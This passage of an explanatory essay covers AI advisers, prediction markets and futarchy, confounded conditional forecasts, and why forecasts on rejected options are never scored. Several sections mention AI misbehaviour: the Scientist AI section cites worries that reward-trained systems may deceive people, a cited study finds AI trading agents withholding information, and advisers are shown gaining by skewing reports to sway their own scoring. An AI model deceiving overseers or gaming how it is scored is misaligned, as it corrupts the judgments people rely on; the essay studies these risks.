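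A later system, *GUIDE* (2026), gets the weights by questioning the user. Each option's measured features come from a developer or from earlier data. The system keeps many candidate sets of weights, each of which ranks the options, and asks the question that should most reduce its uncertainty about the ranking. Suppose a resident might value the wetland at 1, 3, 5 or 10 million. Asking whether it is worth more than 4 million settles whether this resident should want the barrier, while asking about 8 million settles this only if the answer is yes. Nobody can score the resident's answers against later events, although the system could check them against further answers.

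Even with good forecasts and weights, a model can combine them badly. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) deals with cases where the model supplies a probability and the problem states the payoffs, so the model only has to compare expected values, as the town did. In these cases people supply the weights, and they can check whether the model's recommendation follows from its own probability.

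### Scientist AI

An assistant can keep forecasts and utilities in separate steps and still have preferences about the result. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes an adviser that has no such preferences. This *Scientist AI* would explain and predict without trying to bring about any outcome. Bengio and his colleagues worry that training an AI to maximise rewards can give it goals that nobody intended, and that a capable system might deceive people to achieve them.

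*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) works out the theory. Its central component is a Predictor that takes a true-or-false statement, such as "the river will pass the agreed mark by 2050", and returns a probability. Two features of the Predictor's training are meant to keep it from acquiring goals.

First, most text enters the training set as a record that somebody said something. If a resident calls the wetland priceless, the data record that the resident said so. The Predictor can use this as evidence of what residents think or how they will vote, without adopting the resident's opinion.

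The second is *consequence-invariant* training, which scores the Predictor on how well its probabilities fit a fixed body of evidence, and never on what happens because somebody used a prediction. If a 12% flood forecast persuades the town to build, the Predictor's score doesn't change. A system trained on the results of its own advice might learn that some forecasts lead to outcomes that earn better scores.

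The weights come from people, through separate software that decides what to do with the predictions. Before releasing an answer, this software asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm would be with and without the release. If $p_1$ is the probability with it and $p_0$ the probability without it, the software withholds the answer when

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha.$$

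People choose the threshold $\alpha$ and define the harm. If releasing an answer raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the left side is about 0.70. If the chance rises from one in a million to two in a million, the left side is about 0.69, even though the increase is 10,000 times smaller. A threshold of 0.5 would block both answers, and a threshold of 1 would allow both. Anyone who adopts this formula is making a value judgment that the two cases deserve the same treatment.

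Definitions of harm are also ambiguous, so the 2025 proposal would block an AI agent's action if it was too likely to violate *any* plausible interpretation of the safety rules. If a town prohibited "serious flood damage", the phrase might mean one flooded street or a ruined centre, and the software would have to check the action against both.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Roughly, a harmful plan could pass the check only if the Predictor underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among possible Predictors, and nothing in the training rewards them. The proof doesn't cover errors caused by too little data, or people who deliberately misuse accurate predictions. The design is also incomplete, because Bengio and colleagues list requirements for converting ordinary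 text into records of who said what but don't provide an algorithm for it. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection, to use alongside independent verification and operational controls.

### AI traders

In a futarchy, AI systems could do the betting while the elected council still set the weights in the welfare measure. Each trader's profit would depend on how well it predicted that measure. Alexander thinks AI could solve the problem of thin markets by making skilled forecasting cheap. An AI forecast on FutureSearch, a commercial service, took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, hundreds of agents could bet on a question as small as the town's barrier. Alexander also expects markets to be useful when different companies' AI systems disagree, because people wouldn't have to pick one system to trust.

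Existing tests of AI traders use ordinary prediction markets. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gives six leading models the same tools and has them trade for profit on real platforms, where they make new decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. The models can hold a bet until the event or sell earlier to profit from a change in price, so their profits reflect both forecasting and trading skill.

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), agents with private information traded in experimental markets and could also make public announcements. In 99% of the markets, agents on average withheld information, making announcements that were shorter than their private reasoning and had little to do with it. They revealed no more on their last turn, when they had nothing to lose by it, which suggests that they didn't plan ahead. This matters less if their trades carry the information, but a council that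 wanted reasons as well as prices would get poor reasons.

The law paper *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) suggests designing the traders as well. A theoretical result shows that if traders have a particular attitude to risk and return, the market's decision approaches the result of a vote in which each voter has the ideal weight. Human traders generally won't have this attitude, but designers could program AI agents to act on it. The paper calls building such a system an exercise in imagination for now.

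### Keeping advisers away from their own marks

Whoever pays for advice must later judge how good it was, and the adviser may be able to influence that judgment. Suppose the town hires a consultant to forecast whether a storm will cause "significant damage" and bases the fee on the Brier score. The consultant thinks the chance is 50%, and reporting that gives an expected penalty of 0.25. But the official who later judges the damage will have read the consultant's report. If a forecast of 70% would make the official 70% likely to find the damage significant, reporting 70% lowers the expected penalty to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The consultant does better by exaggerating, even though the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

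This example uses a calculation from *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026). As a general remedy, the paper proposes letting an adviser's report influence the decision but not the *label*, the finding that determines the adviser's score.

In Della Penna's main example, a customer wants to move a working computer system and several AI providers submit plans and forecasts. A single language model could read the reports, choose a provider, judge whether the job succeeded, explain the result and set the payments. Della Penna would divide this work into four parts:

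1. The institution converts each report into a standard record of claims, forecasts and evidence, so that persuasive wording alone counts for nothing.
2. It makes a public decision, using all of these records.
3. It scores each provider with evidence from outside that provider's own report, such as hidden tests, later audits or the customer's acceptance of the work.
4. It writes an explanation based on the recorded decision and evidence.

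The advisers supply the forecasts and may recommend an option. The principal supplies the weights in a written "constitution", which in this case covers completion time, reliability, security, reversibility and cost. Separate prompts for the decision and the evaluation aren't enough to keep the two independent if the evaluator sees the adviser's report or a summary of it. Separate calls to one model can also share biases, and language models acting as judges tend to favour their own text.

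The adviser's report usually still has some influence on the label, and Della Penna calculates how much is possible before honest advice may stop being the most profitable choice. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference, in probability, between the actual label and one that ignored the report. If payments range from $0 to $1,000, this influence can reduce the advantage of honest advice by up to 2 × 1,000 × $\varepsilon$ dollars, which is $100 at $\varepsilon$ = 0.05. Suppose honest advice would earn $150 more than the best dishonest report if the label were unaffected, and the adviser could gain $40 by steering the decision. Honesty still pays, because $150 is more than the $100 possible loss plus the $40 gain. At $\varepsilon$ = 0.08, the possible loss is $160, and honesty may no longer pay. Raising the payments wouldn't help, because the possible loss would grow in proportion.

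Della Penna proposes experiments to measure leakage but reports no results from them. The method also does not improve the constitution, so an institution that follows the method can faithfully carry out bad values. If the town sees only the results of the option it picks, an adviser's recommendation determines which outcome can be scored. Della Penna leaves that problem to other incentive schemes.

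### Few tests of conditional forecasts

All these designs need forecasts of what would happen under each option, and few studies have tested language models on such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's finding that AI systems did worse on conditional questions is now more than a year old. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, covers only systems that contribute to scored predictions, which excludes forecasts about options that nobody takes. It also finds no good evidence that language models extend series of numbers more accurately than specialised forecasting models. The town might do better to estimate the chance of a flood with a hydrological model and use the language model to find and interpret reports.

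The closest recent test is in *No Note Is an Island* (November 2026), a study of crowdsourced fact-checking. It includes 40 questions about the effects of five policy events on the Chinese social network Weibo. Language models and twelve people familiar with Weibo's fact-checking notes received the text of each policy and up to 90 days of earlier data. They then predicted whether each of four outcomes would increase, decrease or stay stable in the first two weeks and from day 29 to day 90.

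The researchers could not observe what would have happened without the policies, so they estimated it with a statistical model fitted to the earlier data. They labelled an outcome "stable" if the real figure was within 20% of the estimate. Of the 40 outcomes, 16 were increases, 13 were stable and 11 were decreases, so a forecaster who always answered "increase" would be right 40% of the time.

This comes closer to what the town needs than an ordinary forecasting contest, because the questions concern the difference a policy makes. But the correct answers are estimates, so an error in the statistical model could lower a good forecaster's score. The 40 questions also cover only five events, and their periods overlap, so they provide much less evidence than 40 independent questions would. All five policies took effect, so the test doesn't show how well anyone predicts what an unadopted policy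 would have done.

Companies already sell conditional forecasts. After seeing a draft of Alexander's article, FutureSearch added a feature that forecasts the effect of a choice. Alexander considers this an advantage over betting markets because a user can tell an AI which effect they mean, even if nobody can grade the answer afterwards. This makes the forecast easier to get, but the user has to trust it based on the system's record on other questions.

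### What separation offers, and why users may not want it

Keeping the two parts separate makes mistakes easier to trace. If the town builds and the barrier costs 9 million instead of 6, the cost estimate was wrong, and the town can trust its source less next time. If residents are angry about losing the wetland, the council may have chosen a poor value for $w$, and voters can replace the council. An adviser who had only said "build" could blame a bad outcome on either the estimate or the choice of $w$.

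Separating forecasts from value judgments also makes advice easier to update. A new council that values the wetland differently can reuse the old forecasts, and if better modelling changes the estimated flood risk, nobody has to reopen the argument about the wetland's value. When someone asks an AI about voting, Alexander would like it to describe what the country might look like under each candidate and then discuss which result the voter prefers.

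Supplying only the facts is hard in practice because people often want to know what to do. *Bloomberg Terminals for the Rest of Us*, by someone decision-makers pay to think about the future, argues that more, faster and more accurate forecasts won't by themselves be useful to those who decide. A busy council that receives twenty probabilities may ask its AI system whether to build, and the answer will combine the system's forecasts with whatever weights it happened to give the different outcomes.

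The council can't work out those weights from the answer alone. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that the same choice can fit different preferences if the beliefs behind it differ. An AI that values the wetland at 3 million should recommend building the barrier if it expects a 10-point cut in flood risk, and so should an AI that values the wetland at 13 million but expects a 20-point cut.

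Asking the system for its probabilities helps if its recommendation is based on them. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tested this with medical diagnoses and found that models' stated probabilities often left out some of the information behind their decisions. The omissions were small for the strongest models, so those models' probabilities are a useful but imperfect guide to their choices.

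People may also reject a forecast when they dislike what it implies. Two AI systems gave Alexander estimates of 1% and 2.2% for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI development, verified by monitoring data centres. Alexander's movement was putting much of its money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided the systems were probably unreliable on this question. He may be right, but he admits it looks bad to reject their forecasts the first time these seriously conflict with his views.

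The adviser can give the town a short answer without hiding the weights: "Build if you value the wetland at less than 4 million." This is nearly as easy to use as a plain recommendation, and the council still makes the value judgment. It works well because only one weight is disputed. If there were five, the adviser would have to describe which combinations favour building, and a council might well go back to asking for a yes or no.

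## The difference between a conditional forecast and the effect of a choice

Every design described so far needs forecasts of what would happen under each option. An accurate forecast can still mislead the council, because "the chance of a flood if the town builds the barrier" can mean two things.

A conditional forecast can give the chance of a flood given that the town chooses to build. Statisticians call this a conditional probability and write it $P(Y \mid A)$, for an outcome $Y$ and a choice $A$. It covers the situations in which the town would build, so it reflects whatever would lead the town to build.

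The phrase can also mean the chance of a flood if someone makes the town build, whatever the reasons for or against. This is written $P(Y \mid do(A))$. The *causal effect* of building is the difference between this probability and the matching one for not building. If the town decided by tossing a coin, both readings would give the same number, because the toss carries no information about the river. The readings can differ because towns don't usually decide at random whether to build flood barriers.

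### A survey that reverses the advice

Suppose the town will survey the river before it decides whether to build. The survey is equally likely to show high or low risk, and the town will build only if it shows high risk.

| Survey result | Flood risk without barrier | Flood risk with barrier | What the town does |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 20% | 3% | Builds |
| Low risk | 4% | 1% | Doesn't build |
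| Average | 12% | 2% | |

The barrier still cuts the risk from 12% to 2% on average. Suppose a forecaster has to answer before the survey. If the town builds, the survey must have shown high risk, so the right forecast is 3%. If the town doesn't build, the survey must have shown low risk, so the right forecast is 4%. These answers have the best possible expected Brier score.

A council that mistook the gap between these forecasts for the barrier's effect would think the barrier removes only one percentage point of risk. Under the earlier rule, $w < 100(p_0 - p_1) - 6$, it would then build only if $w$ were below −5, so the barrier would look like a waste of money even if the wetland were worthless. The threshold is 4 if the council uses the barrier's average effect, and 11 after a high-risk survey.

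Betting markets would have the same problem. The earlier prices, $99 for the "build" asset and $98 for the "no barrier" asset, were based on the assumption that the town's decision carried no information about the flood risk. Now a bet on building stands only when the river is dangerous. Before the survey, traders who understand this will pay $98 for the "build" asset and $106 for the "no barrier" asset.

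The river's real risk is a *confounder*, something that influences both the choice and the outcome. If the council relied on the misleading forecasts and dropped the barrier regardless of the survey, the forecasts would also become wrong. A town that ignores a high-risk survey has a 20% chance of a flood, not 4%.

One solution is to ask for a separate forecast for each survey result and average them, which gives 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 1% = 2% with the barrier. But the town never builds after a low-risk survey, so nobody can check the 1% forecast against what happens, and the exchange would cancel every bet on it.

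### Confounded markets and evidential decisions

Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, gave an early example of how this could affect futarchy. American voters want to know whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely, so they set up a market. The world is in one of seven equally likely states, and in none of them does the winner affect whether there is an attack:

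| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un stays in power | 2 states, attack in 1 | 2 states, attack in 1 |
| Rebels overthrow Kim | 1 state, no attack | 2 states, no attack |

An attack happens in two of the seven states, so the chance is 2/7 whoever the voters elect. But an attack happens in one of the three states where Clinton wins and one of the four where Bush wins. The market will therefore show 1/3 for Clinton and 1/4 for Bush, and voters who follow it will elect Bush to avoid a danger that Clinton's election wouldn't cause. Everyone in the example agrees on all the facts, so better-informed traders wouldn't help.

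In this example, the election result depends on something other than the market. Anders_H thought the problem would go away if the country committed to choosing the president by market prices alone, and commenters pointed out that Hanson's futarchy already works this way. The example is therefore a better objection to advisory markets than to futarchy.

Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that futarchy implements *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the option with the best expected outcome given that you chose it. *Causal decision theory* recommends the option with the best effects. The standard example of their disagreement is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would also take a second box containing $1,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes,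 because the money is already in place. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a market on your winnings would price taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000, so futarchy would take one box.

Traders' views about decision theory don't affect these prices. According to *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal*, a conditional market concerns what happens in worlds where the choice occurs. A trader who favours causal decision theory therefore still has to bet on $P(Y \mid A)$ to make money. Hanson replies that markets will settle on whichever conditional estimate wins the most bets, and that decision-makers should use that estimate too.

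This philosophical dispute matters little for the town once the council has read the survey. The council's decision is then no new evidence about the river, so it would compare 20% with 3% under either theory. The theories' recommendations differ only when a choice is evidence of something the chooser doesn't already know. Market prices set before the survey don't reflect information that the council will have when it decides.

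### Dynomight's two coins

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight made the general point in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) that conditional prices don't measure effects. In 2025 Dynomight argued that the problem remains even if the market makes the decision.

The argument is that traders care only about what an asset is worth if its option wins, because their bets are refunded otherwise. An option wins when its price is high, and other traders will have bid it up partly because of things they know. So a bet that stands is evidence that the option is good, and each trader should be willing to pay more than their own estimate.

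Suppose a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of heads. A bet that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents. But suppose a laboratory will first scan the coin and cancel the bet if heads is less likely than tails. The bet then stands only if the chance of heads is 60%, so a trader should pay up to 60 cents for it. A market full of well-informed people also gives information about the coin's bias, but less reliably than the scan.

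This would be fairly harmless if it raised all prices equally, but it can also put them in the wrong order, as Dynomight's main example shows. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund all bets on the other. A is slightly better, but suppose other traders are likely to find out which way B always lands. If it always lands heads, they bid its price up and B's buyers win. If it always lands tails, the price collapses and B's buyers get their money back. A contract on B could then be worth nearly $1, while one on A is worth 60 cents.

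Dynomight also offers a theorem to show that changing the payouts can't fix this. Say a trader pays $x$, the final price is $y$ and the outcome is $z$. The organiser can choose any payout formula $f(x,y,z)$, but must refund $x$ if the final price is below some cutoff $c$. The trader's expected payout is

$$x\,P(y<c) + P(y \ge c)\,E[f(x,y,z) \mid y \ge c].$$

The conditional forecast doesn't depend on what the option would have achieved in cases where its price falls below the cutoff. Two traders who disagree only about those cases will make the same bets, even though they have different beliefs about the option's average effect.

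Two hydrologists in the town might agree that the flood risk with a barrier is 3% after a high-risk survey, but disagree about the risk with a barrier after a low-risk survey, which one puts at 1% and the other at 4%. Averaged over the two survey results, their estimates are 2% and 3.5%. The town never builds after a low-risk survey, so no payout scheme of this kind can get them to reveal the difference.

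The theorem is correct, but it shows only that prices can't always equal average effects, and a decision market only has to rank the best option first. The hydrologists' disagreement wouldn't change what the town should do, because even a barrier that cut the risk from 4% to 1% would cost too much. The two-coin example is the more serious objection because there the prices rank the options in the wrong order.

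### The coin experiment on Manifold

A Manifold user named Bolton Bailey created real markets on the two coins. Bailey would reveal the nature of coin B 24 hours before trading closed, then flip the coin whose market had the higher price and cancel the other market. Everyone knew the 60% and 59% figures from the start.

Before the reveal, traders bid coin B up to about 90%, according to the Manifold newsletter's *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Another user opened derivative markets on the two coins to try to correct the gap, but the gap remained. After the reveal, prices came to reflect the coins' real chances, as Dynomight acknowledged.

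The high price makes sense if traders weren't quite sure that the right coin would win after the reveal. If $\alpha$ is the chance of the wrong coin winning, a contract on B is worth

$$\frac{0.59(1-\alpha)}{0.59(1-\alpha) + 0.41\alpha}.$$

This is $1 when $\alpha$ is zero and about 90 cents when $\alpha$ is 14%. Traders using play money may have had other reasons to stop at 90 cents, but the experiment clearly produced the distortion that Dynomight predicted.

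Dynomight took the result as a vindication. The newsletter accepted the result but compared the setup to gerrymandering, which distorts elections but which few people consider a fatal flaw in representative government. It argued that the experiment needed three unusual conditions: traders knew the exact odds, they knew that decisive information would arrive before the market closed, and the market price determined the choice. The second condition matters most. Exact odds make the bias easy to see, but it arises even if traders only suspect that someone will learn more before the decision.

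The newsletter also described a trial in which Manifold users played a best-of-seven series of rock paper scissors against a user called Tumbles. They chose each move by its price in a market on winning the series, and they won 4–3. Random moves would win such a series half the time, so the result is very weak evidence for futarchy, as the newsletter more or less acknowledges.

### Hanson's reply

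Hanson calls this problem *decision selection bias* and has discussed it for decades. His 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, list it as a potential problem. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), his reply to Dynomight, he argues that the bias arises only if traders set a price, new information then comes out, and somebody uses that information to decide. Bailey's experiment followed this order, and so does the town if it runs its markets before the survey.

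The town could fix this by publishing the survey first, opening the markets for a short, announced period and deciding as soon as they close. After a high-risk result, the "build" asset is worth $98 and the "no barrier" asset $90. After a low-risk result, they are worth $100 and $106. In both cases, the better choice has the higher price. Traders also need to know when the town will decide. Otherwise, as *Futarchy Details* explains, they will guess what information might come out before then and adjust their prices.

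Hanson would let people who have secret information trade on it. A councillor who has seen an unpublished engineering report could then move the price before the decision, instead of leaving traders to guess what the report says.

Dynomight gave a counterexample to the remedy of deciding at once. In a second version of the coin game, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30 every day. A 1 ends trading immediately, a 2 reveals what kind of coin B is, and any other number changes nothing. Trading is equally likely to end before or after the reveal, so a contract on B is worth about 74 cents. That price can be badly wrong when the organiser decides, leading them to flip B even though A is better.

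Hanson agrees that this price would be biased. He would hold a new market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option. Before the town's survey, "build now" is worth $99 and "reject now" $98. Waiting is worth $102 on average, because it leads to $98 after a high-risk result and $106 after a low-risk one. The market would correctly rank waiting first, and its three-point advantage over building now is the most the town should give up for the survey.

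It is less clear how often the bias would matter without these precautions. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson imagines a board that knows exactly what the company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders know only the range of possibilities. In the worst case, dismissal is better on average, but the conditional price is higher if the executive stays. Hanson varies how closely the two values move together and concludes that such reversals are rare. But this result comes from a simple geometric model, which actual boards and councils may not resemble.

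Hanson's remedies also require the decision-maker to cooperate. For example, a resident who wants to know how the council's choice will affect house prices can't make the council decide by market price. If the council sometimes decided at random, conditional prices would also reflect the effects of its choice, but *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* includes the objection that this too works only for people who opt in.

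### When a trader's own bid tips the choice

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, thinks Dynomight's argument overlooks the trader whose bid changes the decision. Suppose an organiser will flip a coin only if contracts on heads sell for more than 50 cents, and a trader thinks heads has a 40% chance. Paying 45 cents may be sensible, because the flip will go ahead only if somebody who knows more pushes the price past 50. But a trader whose own bid pushes the price from 49 to 51 can't take the rise as evidence that somebody knows more, so they would be paying 51 cents for a contract they value at 40.

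On this view, the bias inflates the prices of options that look unlikely to win, but it shouldn't make a bad option rank first. A council could therefore trust the market's top choice even if it didn't trust the prices. Dynomight accepted part of this. A trader who knows that theirs is the last bid has a reason to bid honestly, although everyone might then wait until the final second to bid.

Soares's argument works when nobody will learn anything more before the decision, but it fails in the second version of the coin game. If coin B's chance of being the always-heads kind drops to 45%, a trader can still put B in first place by paying 61 cents for it. Half the time, trading ends before the reveal, the organiser flips B, and the buyer loses 16 cents on average. The other half of the time, the reveal comes first, and the buyer has a 45% chance of gaining 39 cents and otherwise gets a refund,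 which averages to a gain of about 17.6 cents. The purchase is profitable overall, so a trader can rationally make the organiser more likely to choose a coin they consider 15 points worse than A.

With Dynomight's original 59% coin, about a 4% chance that the reveal comes before the decision is enough to make B worth more than 60 cents to a buyer whose bid puts B first.

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that in some decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by getting a worse option chosen. Say the town is comparing two barrier designs and no news is coming. Traders price the first correctly at $99 but price the second at $90 when it is worth $98. A trader who only corrects the second price earns nothing, because the town will still choose the first design and the exchange will refund trades on the second. But a trader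 who sells the first design down to $97 and buys the second up to $98 gets the second built. The exchange then cancels the sales, and the trader keeps the profit on the purchases.

This trader never pays more for the second design than it is worth, so they do nothing that Soares says a sensible trader would avoid, but the town still gets the worse barrier. The scheme works only if nobody bids the first design's price back up before the market closes, which is a reasonable hope in a busy market but not in a thin one.

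### Can the market create the bias by itself?

In both coin games, the organiser supplies the new information. An objection from January 2026 is that a market doesn't need an outside source of information, because its approval of a policy is evidence of what the traders collectively know. This would undermine Hanson's remedy of putting the market in charge.

The objection's main example is an expensive monument to prosperity. Suppose the town's welfare measure will be 110 in a good decade and 90 in a bad one, with equal chances, and the monument would lower it by 1 either way. Traders think the market would approve the monument in 70% of good decades and 30% of bad ones. Expected welfare given approval is 0.7 × 109 + 0.3 × 89 = 103. Expected welfare given rejection is 0.3 × 110 + 0.7 × 90 = 96. The market therefore approves the monument by a margin of seven points, even though everyone knows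 it would lower welfare.

The belief that approval means good times can sustain itself, because traders with good news about the economy then buy the "approve" asset, and so approval does tend to come in good times. The same process could cause a useful policy, such as an economic rescue package, to be rejected if approving it would signal trouble. The flood barrier is like the rescue package. Traders with worrying information about the river would favour building it, so a vote to build would suggest that the river is dangerous.

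The calculation is valid, but it assumes the 70% and 30% instead of deriving them from how people trade. Soares's point counts against the example at the very end of trading. If the prices are 103 and 96 and the decision depends only on them, a trader who can see both prices learns nothing more from the approval. Someone who expects 103 with the monument should expect 104 without it. They could buy the "reject" asset from 96 up to just above 103, get the monument rejected and make a profit.

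The trader would need enough money to push up the "reject" price, though. Other traders might take the rising price as a sign of bad times and sell. If the monument still wins, the exchange refunds the purchases and the trader gains nothing. So the mistaken belief can survive when nobody can outbid the people who hold it.

The objection is stronger earlier in the trading period. Hanson wants no new information between pricing and decision, but each bid reveals a little of what the bidder knows. Traders in the "build" market therefore have to consider what they will have learned from one another if the barrier wins. A short final period reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The bias is likely to be largest when knowledge is scattered among many people, which is also when a market is most useful.

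There is little evidence from markets in actual use. In the mid-2000s Ford ran internal markets on how much customers would like certain car features, but results would come only for features that Ford tested. Features that traded at low or middling prices turned out to be badly overpriced. Perhaps traders reasoned that Ford would test an odd feature only if the company knew something good about it. But traders may also have been too optimistic, and Ford may have cancelled some markets instead of settling them, which could distort the results.

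The bias is therefore harder to avoid than Hanson suggests, though it isn't a fatal flaw in futarchy. His precautions deal with surveys, announcements and secret reports, the sources of bias that a council can most easily identify. They give much less assurance when the options are as close as the town's, because even a small inference that traders draw from a decision can then reverse the order of the prices.

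### What an AI system learns from past choices

An AI adviser doesn't have to bet, and a user can tell it which of the two probabilities they want. But it learns from records of choices that people made for reasons. Suppose its training data describe 1,000 towns like this one. The 500 with dangerous rivers built barriers and had 15 floods, and the 500 with safer rivers built nothing and had 20. A system trained on these records will learn that the chance of a flood is 3% with a barrier and 4% without one. When the council asks what will happen if it builds, the system may answer with this pattern instead of the effect of a barrier.

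More records of the same kind wouldn't help. *Causal Interventions in Bond Multi-Dealer-to-Client Platforms* (2025) describes the same difficulty for businesses that use past data to set prices. Correlations in the data may not hold once the business starts acting on them, so analysts have to work out whether they can estimate the effect of a price from the data. If they can't, somebody has to run an experiment. A language model is also trained on engineering textbooks and explanations of why towns built what they did, so it may well be able to work out that barriers reduce flooding. But training it to predict text doesn't guarantee that it will use this knowledge when a familiar correlation gives an easier answer.

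A related error can occur when a system makes choices itself. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, illustrates it with a game in which one box hides a prize and another hides a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on the expert's games learns that the opened box always contains the prize. If the model then picks one of the two boxes at random, it will predict a prize with near certainty, although the real chance is 50%. It makes this error because it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it.

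*Shaking the foundations* (2021) demonstrates this *self-delusion* with a choice among five slot machines. The training data came from experts who knew which machine was best. A model that treated its own choices as if they were the experts' tended to repeat whatever it had already picked, and often settled on the wrong machine. An AI adviser could make a similar mistake if it recommended a flood barrier, read in the council's minutes that the town had decided to build one, and concluded that the river must be more dangerous than it had thought.

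Further training can correct the error. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) finds that a model can learn the structure of a task from other people's records, and that retraining it on data that match what it can observe can then remove the delusion. This is easy in a game the model can play thousands of times, but harder when a town builds one barrier and waits decades for the result.

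Learning from rewards doesn't automatically solve the problem either. In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) shows that an agent that repeats whatever has worked best will end up following evidential decision theory. An adviser that applied this rule to the 1,000 towns would recommend against barriers, since the towns without them had nearly as few floods and spent nothing.

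These results come from simple games and theory, so they don't show how often current AI systems confuse the two probabilities. To reduce the risk, the town should give the system the survey result, request both forecasts for that same result, and compare them (20% with 3%). It can also ask again, adding that the council will decide by drawing lots. If the forecasts change, the system was treating the council's choice as evidence about the river.

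## Why forecasts about the rejected option are never scored

The town can test only one of its two forecasts, the 12% chance of a flood without the barrier or the 2% chance with it. Reading the survey first deals with confounding, but the town still sees only the outcome of the option it chooses.

### Open questions, annulled questions and counterfactual claims

A forecast may lack a result only because it is too early to know. If someone asks today whether the river will pass the agreed mark by 2050, the question is *open*, and scoring has to wait. In the meantime, people can check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent. Anyone who gives a flood by 2040 a higher chance than a flood by 2050 has made a mistake. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* describes a benchmark that tests language models for this kind of consistency.

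A conditional question is *annulled* if its condition fails, and forecasts on it are never scored, however long we wait. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives the example of two questions about whether Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion, one if Bing's share of the search market passed 5% and the other if it didn't. Forecasters put the probabilities at 56% and 44%, respectively. If Bing's share doesn't pass 5%, Metaculus scores the 44% forecast and annuls the question with the 56% forecast, whatever happens to Alphabet.

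A *counterfactual* claim is about what would have happened. Suppose the town builds the barrier, and years later the mayor says the town would have flooded in 2037 without it. The mayor's claim is about one year and the rain that fell that year, whereas the 12% was a probability stated before anyone knew the weather. The mayor could be right and the 12% could still have been a good forecast.

The town has an advantage over most decision-makers, because engineers could use the river gauge to estimate whether the water would have topped the old banks. But that estimate comes from a model of the river, so anyone who doubts the model can still dispute it. A company that kept its chief executive has no comparable measurement to show how it would have done under another. Babichenko (2026) points out in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* that people can defend almost any bad decision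 by saying that the alternative would have been worse.

### Right about the option taken, wrong about the other

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) distinguish two ways that forecasts can be correct when they influence what they predict. Let $F(Y \mid a)$ be the forecast for option $a$, and $P(Y \mid a)$ the real chance of the outcome if the town takes that option. The forecasts are *observationally correct* if $F(Y \mid a) = P(Y \mid a)$ for every option that the town might still take after hearing them, and *counterfactually correct* if this holds for every option that it certainly won't take. The forecasts affect which options fall into each group, because the council acts on them.

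Say the town values the wetland at 3 million, so it builds if the forecasts put the cut in flood risk above 9 percentage points. The real chances are 12% and 2%. Here are four pairs of forecasts an adviser might give:

| Forecast without barrier | Forecast with barrier | What the town does | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2% | Builds | 0.0196 |
| 40% | 2% | Builds | 0.0196 |
| 95% | 2% | Builds | 0.0196 |
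| 12% | 12% | Doesn't build | 0.1056 |

All four pairs are observationally correct, and each gets the best possible expected score for the option the town takes. Only the first pair is also counterfactually correct. An adviser who gets the 2% right can put any number above 11% in the first column without changing the score.

At this value of $w$, the 40% forecast does no harm, because the town should build anyway. But a town that valued the wetland at 30 million would also build if it believed the forecast, although the barrier is only worth building if the town values the wetland below 4 million. In the last row, the adviser says the barrier is useless, the town believes it, and floods come at exactly the forecast rate. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, a stable situation in which everyone correctly predicts what they see but can stay wrong indefinitely about moves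 nobody makes.

### Why more data doesn't help

If a thousand similar towns took the same advice and all built barriers, about 20 would flood. That would be excellent evidence for the 2% forecast, but it would provide none for the forecast about an unprotected town.

Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*, in which a decision determines which cases get a recorded outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. Courts want to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime before trial, but the outcomes that prediction tools need are missing for people who were detained. In hospitals, likewise, treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery is observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concludes that accuracy on those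 patients isn't enough to judge a model, and relies on experts' guesses about what would have happened to the rest.

Retraining on new results can make a model worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with an example that can be restated in terms of loans. Suppose 90% of applicants belong to group A and 10% to group B, and all of them would repay. The bank's model has one adjustable number, $\theta$, between 0 and some maximum. Raising $\theta$ makes group B look safer and group A look riskier. The bank lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 50%.

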